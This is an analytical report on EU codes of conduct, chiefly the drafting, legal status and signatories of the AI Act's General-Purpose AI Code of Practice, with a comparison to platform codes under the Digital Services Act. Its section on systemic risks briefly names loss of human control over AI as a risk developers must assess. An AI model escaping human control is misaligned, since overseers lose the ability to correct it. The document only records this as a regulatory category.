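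Under the Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Joining a recognised code is voluntary, but it is one way for a platform to show that it is reducing these risks. If a platform refuses an invitation to take part without a proper explanation, a recital allows the Commission to take that into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act. Independent auditors must check each year whether platforms that sign have kept their commitments.

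Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company and three months before the Act's duties began to apply to it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that those duties would remain. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, partly over how it dealt with manipulated information. Two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine was not for leaving the code, which X had been free to do. But the code had also covered advertising archives and researchers' access, and X still had legal duties on both after it left.

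The evidence that leaving the code provoked the investigation into X is weak. In 2024 the Commission also opened proceedings against Meta, partly over disinformation, and Meta had stayed in the code, so signing did not give a platform immunity. Leaving brought no automatic penalty, but X lost a ready-made way to argue that it was reducing risks. It also avoided the reporting and annual audit that came with the code.

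X's decision to stay in the hate speech code suggests why a company might leave one code and not another. The Act already obliges platforms to deal with notices about illegal hate speech, so the code adds fairly little. The disinformation code contains many commitments that no law specifically requires, so leaving it saves a company more work.

Google stayed in the disinformation code but dropped its fact-checking commitments. In January 2025 it told the Commission, which was preparing to recognise the code, that it would not build fact-checks into search results or YouTube, or use them to rank or remove content. It kept other commitments, and the Commission recognised the code the following month. The code took effect under the Act on 1 July 2025, with auditors to check only what each company had agreed to. Google's timing suggests that giving a voluntary code legal force can shrink it,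 since a company has good reason to drop a promise it dislikes before the promise can be enforced. How much a company's signature means therefore depends on which commitments it has accepted.

On 4 December 2026, the Commission asked for evidence for an evaluation of the Digital Services Act that will cover codes of conduct, as The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reported.

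## 2023 to July 2025: how the AI Code was commissioned and drafted

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and Parliament each added such rules to their versions of the law. By autumn 2023 they were negotiating a final text in closed meetings, with Spain chairing the Council. They were moving towards stricter duties for the most powerful models, but neither had suggested leaving the details of these duties to a code of practice.

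### "Mandatory self-regulation"

In a joint paper from November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the governments of Italy, France and Germany objected to "un-tested norms" for foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose AI models. They asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The only mandatory part of their plan was a model card, a document in which a developer describes how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. Developers' own best practices would largely determine its contents. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct this.

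The Commission had followed much the same sequence with platforms before it proposed the Terrorist Content Regulation. The three governments listed that regulation among the laws that already protected Europeans. If they had got their way, the AI episode would have repeated the platform episode much more closely.

*AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributed the change of position to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were then among Europe's best-known developers of such models. The three countries' agreement brought the negotiations close to deadlock because Parliament insisted on binding rules, although Reuters had reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) that the agreement was expected to speed them up.

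### How codes entered the Act

The Commission offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for the most powerful models but weakened the rules overall. The Spanish presidency took up the idea of codes. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

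The presidency's note to member states, dated the next day, combined the two ideas. It listed legal duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. Companies could show that they met these duties by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. A footnote reminded the drafters to add a reference to model cards, which the three governments had wanted.

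The note would have given companies that followed an approved code a presumption of conformity. It would also have required providers of models with systemic risk to engage with the Commission on drawing up codes. The negotiators dropped both provisions from the final Act, so taking part in the drafting was voluntary, as was signing.

Parliament and the Council provisionally settled the question on 7 December 2023, after a first session of 22 hours. The three governments had wanted codes to replace the rules, but Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that codes would complement them. The governments got codes, but not the trial period without binding duties that the codes were meant to provide.

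### Two deadlines

The final Act sets a deadline for a code and gives the Commission the power to write rules if companies fail to produce one. The presidency's note contained neither provision. The negotiators kept no public record, so it is hard to tell who asked for them.

Under Article 56, a code was due by 2 May 2025, and the Commission could impose common rules if there was no adequate code by 2 August, when the duties for new models began to apply.

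The European Commission (2024) overstated this power when it invited companies and others to help draft the Code. It wrote that it "will provide common rules" if the Code proved inadequate, but under the Act it only "may" do so. The Commission had overstated its 2018 recommendation to platforms in a similar way.

Common rules would have applied to every provider, including those that had refused to cooperate. Commission officials would have written these rules, so companies would have had less influence over them. A company that feared strict rules therefore had a reason to help finish the Code.

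The deadline put the Commission under pressure too. If the drafting had failed, companies would have had legal duties from 2 August without an agreed way to show compliance, and the Commission would have had to write and adopt rules in a hurry. Companies knew this, which gave them some leverage over the text.

The final text came out on 10 July, more than two months after the May deadline. The Commission published its finding that the Code was adequate on 1 August, one day before it could have used the fallback. Missing the May deadline had no legal consequence, but missing the August one would have allowed the Commission to set common rules instead. The timing fits the view that the fallback helped get the Code finished, but the legal duties also began on 2 August, which may have had as much effect.

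### Drafters and participants

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It ran a public consultation at the same time, which closed on 18 September with 427 responses. On 30 September, nearly 1,000 people attended an online opening meeting. They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and campaigners.

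AI developers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, and campaign groups needed a presence there. Academics could take part from anywhere. Participants joined one or more of four working groups:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures to reduce those risks;
- the internal management of systemic risk.

Thirteen independent experts chaired or vice-chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose them and did not pay them. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and universities in Montreal and Ottawa. Only the experts responsible for copyright were lawyers.

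| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | One document of 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | One document of 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Four documents with 18 commitments |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | Three chapters with 12 commitments |

Each draft went through online meetings and a round of written comments. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. The third draft came about three weeks late because, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the chairs wanted to take account of the comments and make the text legally robust. In that draft, the chairs dropped the key performance indicators they had introduced in the second, although the Act provides for such indicators "as appropriate". This gave companies more flexibility but left the Commission without an easy way to compare them, a problem it had already faced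 when platforms each counted different things.

The AI Office arranged meetings and gave the chairs legal advice. It also wrote the template for training-data summaries itself, although the Act lists that subject among those a code should cover. In the second draft it inserted a note suggesting that questions about the meaning of systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines. The chairs and the Office evidently did not always agree on what the Code should settle.

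National governments had little influence, even though three of them had first proposed the idea. The AI Board, which represents them, set up its group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun. Governments mostly received briefings on the Code, whereas interior ministers had met with the platforms at the EU Internet Forum. Parliament was consulted on all three drafts, although Article 56 gives it no role.

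The chairs also had to promise not to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission. Outsiders can compare the drafts with what each group asked for, but they usually can't tell why the chairs made a particular change.

### The list of systemic risks

How much a provider must do about systemic risk depends on which risks count. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six that every such company would have to treat as systemic:

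- offensive use of computer hacking;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- the use of AI to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, which also included privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) traced the change to a narrow reading of the Act. On this reading, a risk is systemic only if the unusual capabilities of the most advanced models cause it. Discrimination does not qualify, because a model does not need to be especially capable to discriminate against job applicants.

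The chairs could have defended either the narrow reading or a broader one. The Act's definition supports the narrow reading because it ties systemic risk to such capabilities. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and critics pointed out that the Act's introduction names bias and discrimination as examples.

Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) that this change would also weaken other parts of the Code. Outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified, and a company could refuse to share information about an optional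 risk it had not selected.

Some in the industry wanted the list cut further. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed making manipulation optional as well. It argued that manipulation depends mainly on the product a company builds around a model, so it is hard to measure in the model alone, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems.

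The chairs kept harmful manipulation in the final Code as one of four risks that companies must always address. The other three are weapons of the kinds described above, loss of control and hacking. Automated research is no longer listed separately, and discrimination was not restored to the list, but companies must follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, counted the final text's provisions on fundamental rights as a success for Parliament.

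Neither side got everything it wanted. A company has to consider whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but it may conclude that the risk is not systemic, which the first draft would not have allowed.

### Outside evaluation

The chairs had to decide whether companies could test their own models or must let outsiders do it. Their first draft included a measure on independent expert assessment of both systemic risks and a company's efforts to reduce them.

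Campaign groups wanted compulsory assessments by outsiders, while developers generally preferred to assess their own models. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to find it safe enough to release. There was a similar concern about the EU Internet Forum, which relied largely on platforms' own figures.

In the third draft, the chairs still asked companies to use independent experts, as the British industry association techUK (2025) noted. But they narrowed the requirement, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* that some industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome".

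The unsigned lobbying paper set out the objections in more detail. It noted that the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external testing. It also said that few outsiders had the expertise to judge the most advanced models, and that there were no agreed standards for deciding who was qualified. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only where a model posed new risks, the company lacked enough expertise itself and it could find a suitable assessor.

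The legal point is strong, since a code that explains existing duties should not invent new ones. The shortage of assessors is a weaker reason for making the measure voluntary, because few people will have a reason to become outside assessors if companies never have to hire them.

In the final Code, the chairs required outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A company can skip it if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator early enough and can't find one. The industry had asked for both circumstances to be considered, but it did not get the purely voluntary measure it wanted.

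### Copyright

EU law lets companies copy online material to train AI, but copyright holders can opt out by reserving their rights. Websites often do this through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The Act requires AI developers to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and the chairs had to explain what that meant in practice.

The chairs kept the core of their first copyright proposal to the end. From the first draft onwards, signatories promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to avoid piracy sites. Under the first draft, companies would also have had to make reasonable copyright checks before buying training data from someone else, but the final Code's five copyright measures do not include this. In the final Code, companies commit to giving copyright holders a contact point and a way to complain, which the chairs had at first only encouraged.

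The industry noticed the second change more than the first. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the trade association CCIA Europe said the rules on complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Publishers were unhappy for the opposite reason. The Börsenverein (2025), which represents German publishers and booksellers, argued that the third draft resolved open legal questions at authors' expense. It also warned that an AI company could follow the Code and still be sued for breach of copyright, which would make the Code less useful to AI companies.

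The think tank Bruegel concluded in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that a "subtle weakening" of copyright enforcement had allowed most large developers to sign. It thought vague wording had reassured them because the AI Office would have room to interpret it. Bruegel favours looser rules on training data, so it was not writing as a disappointed copyright holder. Its explanation is plausible, but it offers no direct evidence of what persuaded any particular company.

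### Lobbying and calls for delay

The third draft drew the heaviest criticism, partly because it was the last that most participants would see. Industry associations argued in *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025) that Europe could not afford to miss the benefits of AI and that getting the Code right was crucial. Twelve digital associations called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and said it required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

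Some AI companies wanted fewer obligations, but Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, complained in *EU AI Act* that the third draft had severely weakened the transparency commitments. It was disappointed that the chairs no longer encouraged larger developers to share their evaluations, and argued that researchers need to see one another's results to improve safety tests.

Public transparency also caused the last dispute before publication. The chairs' first draft had a separate measure on it. Under the final text, companies publish summaries of their safety plans and model reports only "as necessary" and send the full reports to the AI Office. Benifei and several other members of Parliament accused the Commission of allowing late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk. BSA (2025), whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final text's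 better protection of trade secrets.

Both reactions describe much the same compromise. Companies found it easier to accept reporting on their models to a regulator than to the public, which includes their competitors. But journalists and researchers cannot check reports they never see, so the arrangement relies heavily on the AI Office's own staff to check them.

The trade group CCIA Europe also said in July that companies had been "left in the dark" and needed more time to prepare, and another trade group, BSA, repeated an earlier request to extend the timetable. The Commission refused to postpone the Act's duties.

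### Did developers have privileged access?

The AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs during every round of drafting. One took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Other participants mostly met the chairs in large online meetings, where few of them got to speak. The Commission said it would keep the workshops transparent, for instance by giving all participants the minutes.

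The complaint became sharper in July 2025, when Benifei and his colleagues asked why Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". They presented the claim about providers as secondhand.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, has defended the special treatment of providers. He points to Article 56(3), under which the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society and others "may support the process". He also argues that only providers have to meet the duties, only they can sign the code, and they know their technology best. He adds that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked.

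The difference in wording was already in the presidency's note of November 2023, so it was not an accident of final editing. This difference supports Peukert's claim that the Act treats providers as more than ordinary participants. But Article 56(3) does not mention private workshops or early access to a final text, and it puts national authorities in the same sentence as providers. Those authorities had no influence, probably because none was operating in time.

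His practical argument is also persuasive, because the chairs could not write workable rules on testing a model without talking to the people who test it. But companies have an interest in weakening rules they will have to follow, so others should be able to hear and answer what developers say. The chairs seem to have recognised the imbalance. When they published the third draft, they planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission, but most of the drafting was over by then.

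It is harder to establish whether access changed the text. Developers won concessions on public transparency and discrimination, but they failed to make outside evaluation voluntary, and the unsigned paper's proposal on manipulation also failed. This looks more like hard bargaining than the industry dictating the text. Benifei concluded that "model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code."

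### Who wrote the promises

Committees that write European technical standards work by consensus, but the chairs of the Code needed neither consensus nor a majority. According to Peukert, they sometimes adopted provisions that most participants opposed. Campaign groups and trade associations could comment on every draft but could not block any of the text.

Yet Peukert also says that the final text reflected the "red lines" of all the main actors. These claims are compatible because the chairs could overrule participants but could not put the Code into effect. For that, they needed large developers to sign it and the Commission and the AI Board to find it adequate.

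Peukert's evidence is that both steps were complete within three weeks of publication. This suggests that the main actors knew roughly what to expect and could accept it. A developer might still have disliked the code but signed it because other ways of proving compliance looked worse. Peukert also helped to run the process he describes, and the confidentiality rule makes his account difficult to check.

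At the EU Internet Forum, the companies had largely written their own promises, and each could adopt some of the Commission's requests and ignore others. For the AI Code, outside experts chose the measures, of which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40. A company could not sign up to only some of the measures within a chapter.

A platform's promise in 2016 was therefore fairly good evidence of what that company was willing to do, and often of what it was already doing. A signature on the Code shows instead that a developer preferred a text written by others, and softened partly to win its support, to the available alternatives. The developer may already have been following some of the measures, and may have accepted others only to get the rest of the Code.

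The chairs issued the final Code as three separately authored chapters, and the Commission let developers choose which ones to sign. A company that objected to the copyright rules could reject that whole chapter and still sign the one on safety.

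## August 2025: what signing the Code does for a company in law

Signing the Code gives a company an officially accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act, along with several advantages that depend on how the Commission chooses to supervise it. It does not give the company a presumption of conformity, which would require the Commission to treat it as compliant until someone showed otherwise. The Act gives that presumption only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, although some legal commentators have attributed it to signatories.

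### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

The legal effect of signing the Code comes mainly from Article 53(4), which covers the duties on documentation, copyright and training data. In the European Commission's text, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is available. Following a harmonised standard has a stronger effect, because it "grants providers the presumption of conformity" as far as the standard covers the duties in question. Article 55(2), reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, contains the same two sentences for models with systemic risk.

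The lawmakers used the word "presumption" only for standards. They had considered using it for codes too, in the Spanish presidency's note of November 2023, but dropped the idea.

If a company followed a recognised standard, the Commission would have to prove that it had broken the Act anyway. Following the Code gives a company good evidence in its favour, but the Commission can weigh that against whatever else it knows about the model.

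The chairs similarly wrote in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive" evidence of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, drew attention to this caveat. The caveat alone proves little, because a presumption is not conclusive either, and the Commission can always rebut a presumption. The contrast between the two sentences in Article 53(4) is the better argument.

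*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written while the chairs were still drafting, gives the opposite reading. It says that once the AI Office finds a code adequate, signatories can use their adherence "as a presumption of conformity", but it cites no provision that would give them one. The mistake is easy to make because Article 53(4) covers codes and standards together, and a company that follows neither must show that it complies by other means.

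The European Parliament and the Council removed most of the remaining doubt in July 2026 with a recital to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act. The recital states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and cannot change it, but this one fits the wording of Article 53(4) and comes from the institutions that passed the Act.

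When the Code came out, no company could have obtained the presumption, because there was no harmonised standard for general-purpose models and the Commission had not asked for one. The word "until" in Article 53(4) suggests that if a standard is published, companies can no longer rely on the Code for the duties it covers.

### What the Commission decided on 1 August 2025

Companies could rely on the Code only after an adequacy assessment. In an opinion published on 1 August 2025, the Commission confirmed that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board made a separate assessment. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Code remains subject to monitoring and may be adapted.

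The Commission and the Board assessed the text of the Code, not whether any company was following it. They had to judge whether the Code covers each duty, so that a company carrying out every relevant measure would have dealt with them all.

The Act is unclear about what kind of endorsement a code needs. Under Article 53(4), a provider must prove compliance by other means if it does not follow an "approved" code. In the 2024 text of Article 56(6), however, "approve" referred to a different step, the adoption of an implementing act, which the Commission did not take in August 2025. On a strict reading, there was no approved code, and even a company that followed every measure would have had to prove compliance by other means, as a non-signatory would.

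The Commission read the Act more generously, writing in its *General FAQ* that providers may rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board have found it adequate. This is the more sensible reading, because the sentence that allows providers to rely on codes does not mention approval. Parliament and the Council confirmed this reading in 2026, when they abolished the approval step and wrote that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". They left the word "approved" in Article 53(4), where it can now only refer to the adequacy assessment.

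### General validity, and why copies of Article 56(6) differ

The Commission could also have used the same approval step to give the Code "general validity". On a broad reading, this would have bound every provider, much as German authorities can extend a collective labour agreement to employers who never signed it. On a narrow reading, borrowed from data protection law, it would have determined only where in the EU the Code applied. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls both readings defensible but prefers the broad one, partly because the narrow one would have added little when the Commission already supervises these providers throughout the EU.

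Recital 117 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, supports each reading to some extent. The lawmakers presented general validity and common rules written by the Commission as alternatives, which suggests that both would have applied to everyone. But they also wrote that providers should be able to use other adequate means if "they choose not to rely on" codes or standards. This second passage seems to be stronger evidence, since a Code that bound everyone would have left providers little of that choice.

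The Omnibus ended the argument by deleting the power. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but some copies of the Act still include the power. SpringLex has the 2024 text, while *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, on another website, has the amended one. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on the same site as the amended text, is presented as a complete account of the changes, but its list of eleven omits this deletion.

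Parliament and the Council also changed who assesses a code. The AI Office and the Board used to do this together, but now the Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This mainly reduces the influence of national governments.

The deletion benefits companies that refuse to sign, because the Commission can no longer use general validity, whatever that would have meant, to extend the Code to them.

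### Signing one chapter

Article 56(7) expressly allows one kind of partial signature. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit itself to the duties in Article 53, which correspond to the chapters on transparency and copyright. It can still sign the safety and security chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which models it will apply the chapter to.

The Act does not mention developers that sign the safety and security chapter but not the other two, as xAI did. The European Commission accepts this, but says a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits "in that respect". xAI can therefore rely on the Code to prove compliance with Article 55, but has to prove compliance with Article 53 in some other way.

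Nobody has much reason to challenge a partial signature in court, since the company gains from it and the Commission gets at least some commitments. One could still object that the Commission found a single Code adequate, so a company that accepts only one of the three chapters does not really adhere to it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued for separate codes in early 2025, pointing out that Article 56(7) refers to codes in the plural. The Commission's practice comes close to that proposal.

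The Commission set no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. If the AI Office updates the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company does not accept future changes in advance.

### What a signatory gains

The Act itself contains two advantages. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when it sets a fine. The other advantages come from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 and its published answers to questions:

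- The Commission will focus its supervision on whether a signatory keeps its commitments, which should make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork.
- Signatories can expect fewer requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office already knows more about how they comply.
- In the first year, the Commission would be lenient with signatories that had not yet carried out every measure.

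These promises are less secure than the two advantages in the Act. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission uses them to guide enforcement. The Commission could revise its approach without asking Parliament or the Council.

The European Commission also worded its promise of leniency in two ways. In one set of answers, it wrote that if signatories did not carry out everything immediately, the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its general FAQ, it wrote only that the Office would "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. A commentator told Tech Policy Press that the Commission had first proposed the arrangement privately to developers and acknowledged it only after press reports.

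The Commission could not fine any developer under these rules before 2 August 2026, so its promise of leniency in the first year offered less than it seemed to. As the same commentator pointed out, though, the Commission could request information during that year and open a full investigation as soon as its powers began. The promise mainly gave signatories some assurance that the Commission would not hold being slow to comply at first against them. Companies that did not sign had no such assurance, although their duties began on the same day.

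The effect on fines is uncertain too. *EU Commission* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, says adherence "may be a mitigating factor". The European Commission's *Article 101*, the text of the provision on fines, requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments but does not guarantee a lower fine. A company that kept its commitments would look careful, but one that signed and then ignored them may look worse than one that made none.

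*The AI Act's GPAI Code* went further and warned that signatories might face additional penalties for breaking the Code. This seems wrong, because Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, mishandling a request for information, failing to take measures the Commission has requested or refusing access to a model. The Commission also states that the Code "does not impose obligations". Still, a company that skips one of the Code's measures may well have broken the legal duty that the measure was meant to meet.

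Article 101 gives providers credit for commitments they offer under Article 93(3) as well as those they make by signing the Code. A non-signatory under scrutiny could therefore earn similar consideration, but the Commission can make Article 93(3) commitments binding, so the company would give up the freedom to withdraw that a signatory keeps.

### What a company must do if it does not sign

In its FAQ, the Commission explained how it expects a non-signatory to prove compliance by other means:

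- It must report to the AI Office the measures it has taken.
- It should explain how these measures meet its duties, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's.
- It may receive more requests for information, including about changes to a model after its release.
- It may also receive more requests for access, so that the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

The gap analysis compares a company's measures with the Code's, even if the company has rejected the Code. A developer that thinks a measure is excessive would have to describe what it does instead and convince officials who have already declared the Code adequate. The Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, so a company may choose another method, but officials are likely to make the same comparison whatever explanation it gives.

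The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to source code and a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to turn off logging that would record the Commission's tests. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They apply to both signatories and non-signatories, but non-signatories can expect to encounter them more often.

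### A company with €10 billion in turnover

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is therefore €300 million, whether or not it has signed. (The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.)

Suppose the Commission suspects that this developer released a model with systemic risk without properly testing whether it could help people hack computer systems.

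| | It signed the safety and security chapter | It did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €300 million | €300 million |
| What the company has to show | That it tested the model as the Code describes | That its own way of testing meets the Act's requirements |
| What the Commission must find before it can fine the company for inadequate testing | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act |
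| Requests for information and access | Probably fewer | Probably more |
| Effect of the Code on the size of a fine | The Commission must consider the company's commitments | No Code commitments to consider |

To fine a signatory that had carried out all the relevant measures, the Commission would have to explain why following a Code it had found adequate was not enough. It would also have to show that the company was at least negligent, which would be hard if the company had followed the Code in good faith. Full adherence may therefore protect a company from fines almost as well as a presumption of conformity would, although the Act does not guarantee this. The Commission could still ask the company to do more.

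A non-signatory that tested its model just as well has met the duty to evaluate it, but it also has to demonstrate this by its own means. Under Article 55(2), such a provider "shall demonstrate" compliance, so the Commission could arguably treat a failure to do so as a breach in its own right, even if the testing was good. An incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information can also lead to a fine, with the same €300 million limit. A company that receives more requests has more chances to give such an answer, however safe its model is.

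Suppose both companies broke the Act in the same way, and the Commission would fine the non-signatory €100 million. The Act does not specify whether the signatory would pay €95 million, €50 million or the full amount. Until the Commission has decided some cases, a company cannot estimate how much this benefit is worth.

The procedure is the same for both. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Steps such as an information request made for an investigation restart that period, but the total is limited to about ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

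A blocked release may be a larger risk for either company than the fine. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. This could cost a developer whose sales depend on its newest model more than €300 million, and signing the Code gives no exemption. The Code also does not cover a chatbot the company builds on its model. The AI Office supervises most such products under separate rules, with separate fines, which the European Parliament and Council set out in the Omnibus.

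### Joining the Forum brought no legal benefit

A platform that joined the EU Internet Forum in 2015 got nothing comparable, and its liability for users' posts did not change. Under the E-Commerce Directive, the test for exemption from that liability was the same for members and non-members. Voluntary work carried some legal risk, because a platform that searched for terrorist content might gain the knowledge that obliged it to act. In September 2017 the Commission assured platforms that they would not automatically lose the exemption by searching, but this applied to all platforms, whether or not they had joined the Forum.

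A Forum member could hope at most for a milder law or none, and no company could secure that alone. The 2018 proposal covered Facebook and YouTube despite their good record on referrals, because the decision to propose a law depended on how other companies behaved. An AI developer that signs the Code gets the benefits of signing even if its competitors refuse.

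## Who signed the Code, who refused and why

Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that 26 companies had signed the whole Code by 1 August 2025, when the Commission published its first list of signatories. They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI had signed only one chapter, Meta had refused, and no Chinese company had signed.

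### How the list shrank

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa had joined since the previous August, and Re-AuditIA was no longer listed. By 1 August 2026 the list was down to 21. AI Studio Delta had joined, but eight small companies had dropped off: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The September list was the same, and no large developer has left.

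The Commission does not explain on its page whether the eight withdrew or officials removed them. The timing suggests a link to the Commission's power to fine developers, which began on 2 August, though leaving would not have helped a firm that feared a fine, because the AI Act's duties apply with or without the Code.

A likelier explanation is that some of these firms had no general-purpose model. The European Commission had invited any "potential future provider" to sign, so a company could sign without having built one. Officials set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ calculations in training, according to TechInformed, and expected that companies adapting somebody else's model would rarely fall under the rules. A small firm could have signed early to show good intentions and later realised that it had no duties the Code could help it meet. This is a guess about Accexible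 and the other firms. If it is right, the fall from 28 to 21 means very little, because the Code was not written for the firms that left.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft

Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign. OpenAI followed on 11 July, the day after the Code's publication, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

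Mistral decided to sign the Code even though it wanted to postpone the duties the Code covers. In the same week, its chief executive and those of more than 40 other European companies asked the Commission for a "two-year clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act, including the duties for general-purpose models, as Euronews (2025) reported. If the duties were going to apply anyway, signing was the simplest way to meet them, and a French company could hardly avoid the EU market.

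OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it argued that the Code reflected much of what it already did. It had published a safety protocol, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and it released "system cards" describing the tests and limits of its major models. The claim is believable for safety and documentation but harder to judge for copyright. OpenAI did not mention copyright, although it did ask the EU to consider how its rules affect the supply of training data.

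OpenAI also used the announcement to promote its business in Europe. It described EU countries as among its top markets and launched a campaign to work with European governments on data centres, schools and public services. A company hoping for public contracts has a good reason not to start by rejecting the Commission's code.

Anthropic likewise wrote that the Code's safety frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. This reason fits the Code's safety and security chapter, which asks companies to write down how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because practices it had already paid for would become a benchmark for its competitors. Anthropic asked for flexibility, noting that it had revised its policy several times in nearly two years. This concern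 is reasonable because the Commission has promised to review the Code only "at least every two years".

Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, Nanna-Louise Linde, wrote that the company was signing to build further trust in its models, but that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification", according to TechInformed. Refusing the Code would not have simplified the Act. Microsoft also sells AI to businesses and public bodies that must follow EU rules themselves, and it helps to show them that it has signed a code the Commission accepts.

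Signing was therefore relatively easy for all four, even if they disliked the AI Act. Each either already did much of what the safety chapter requires or depended too heavily on European customers to want a dispute.

### Google's reservations

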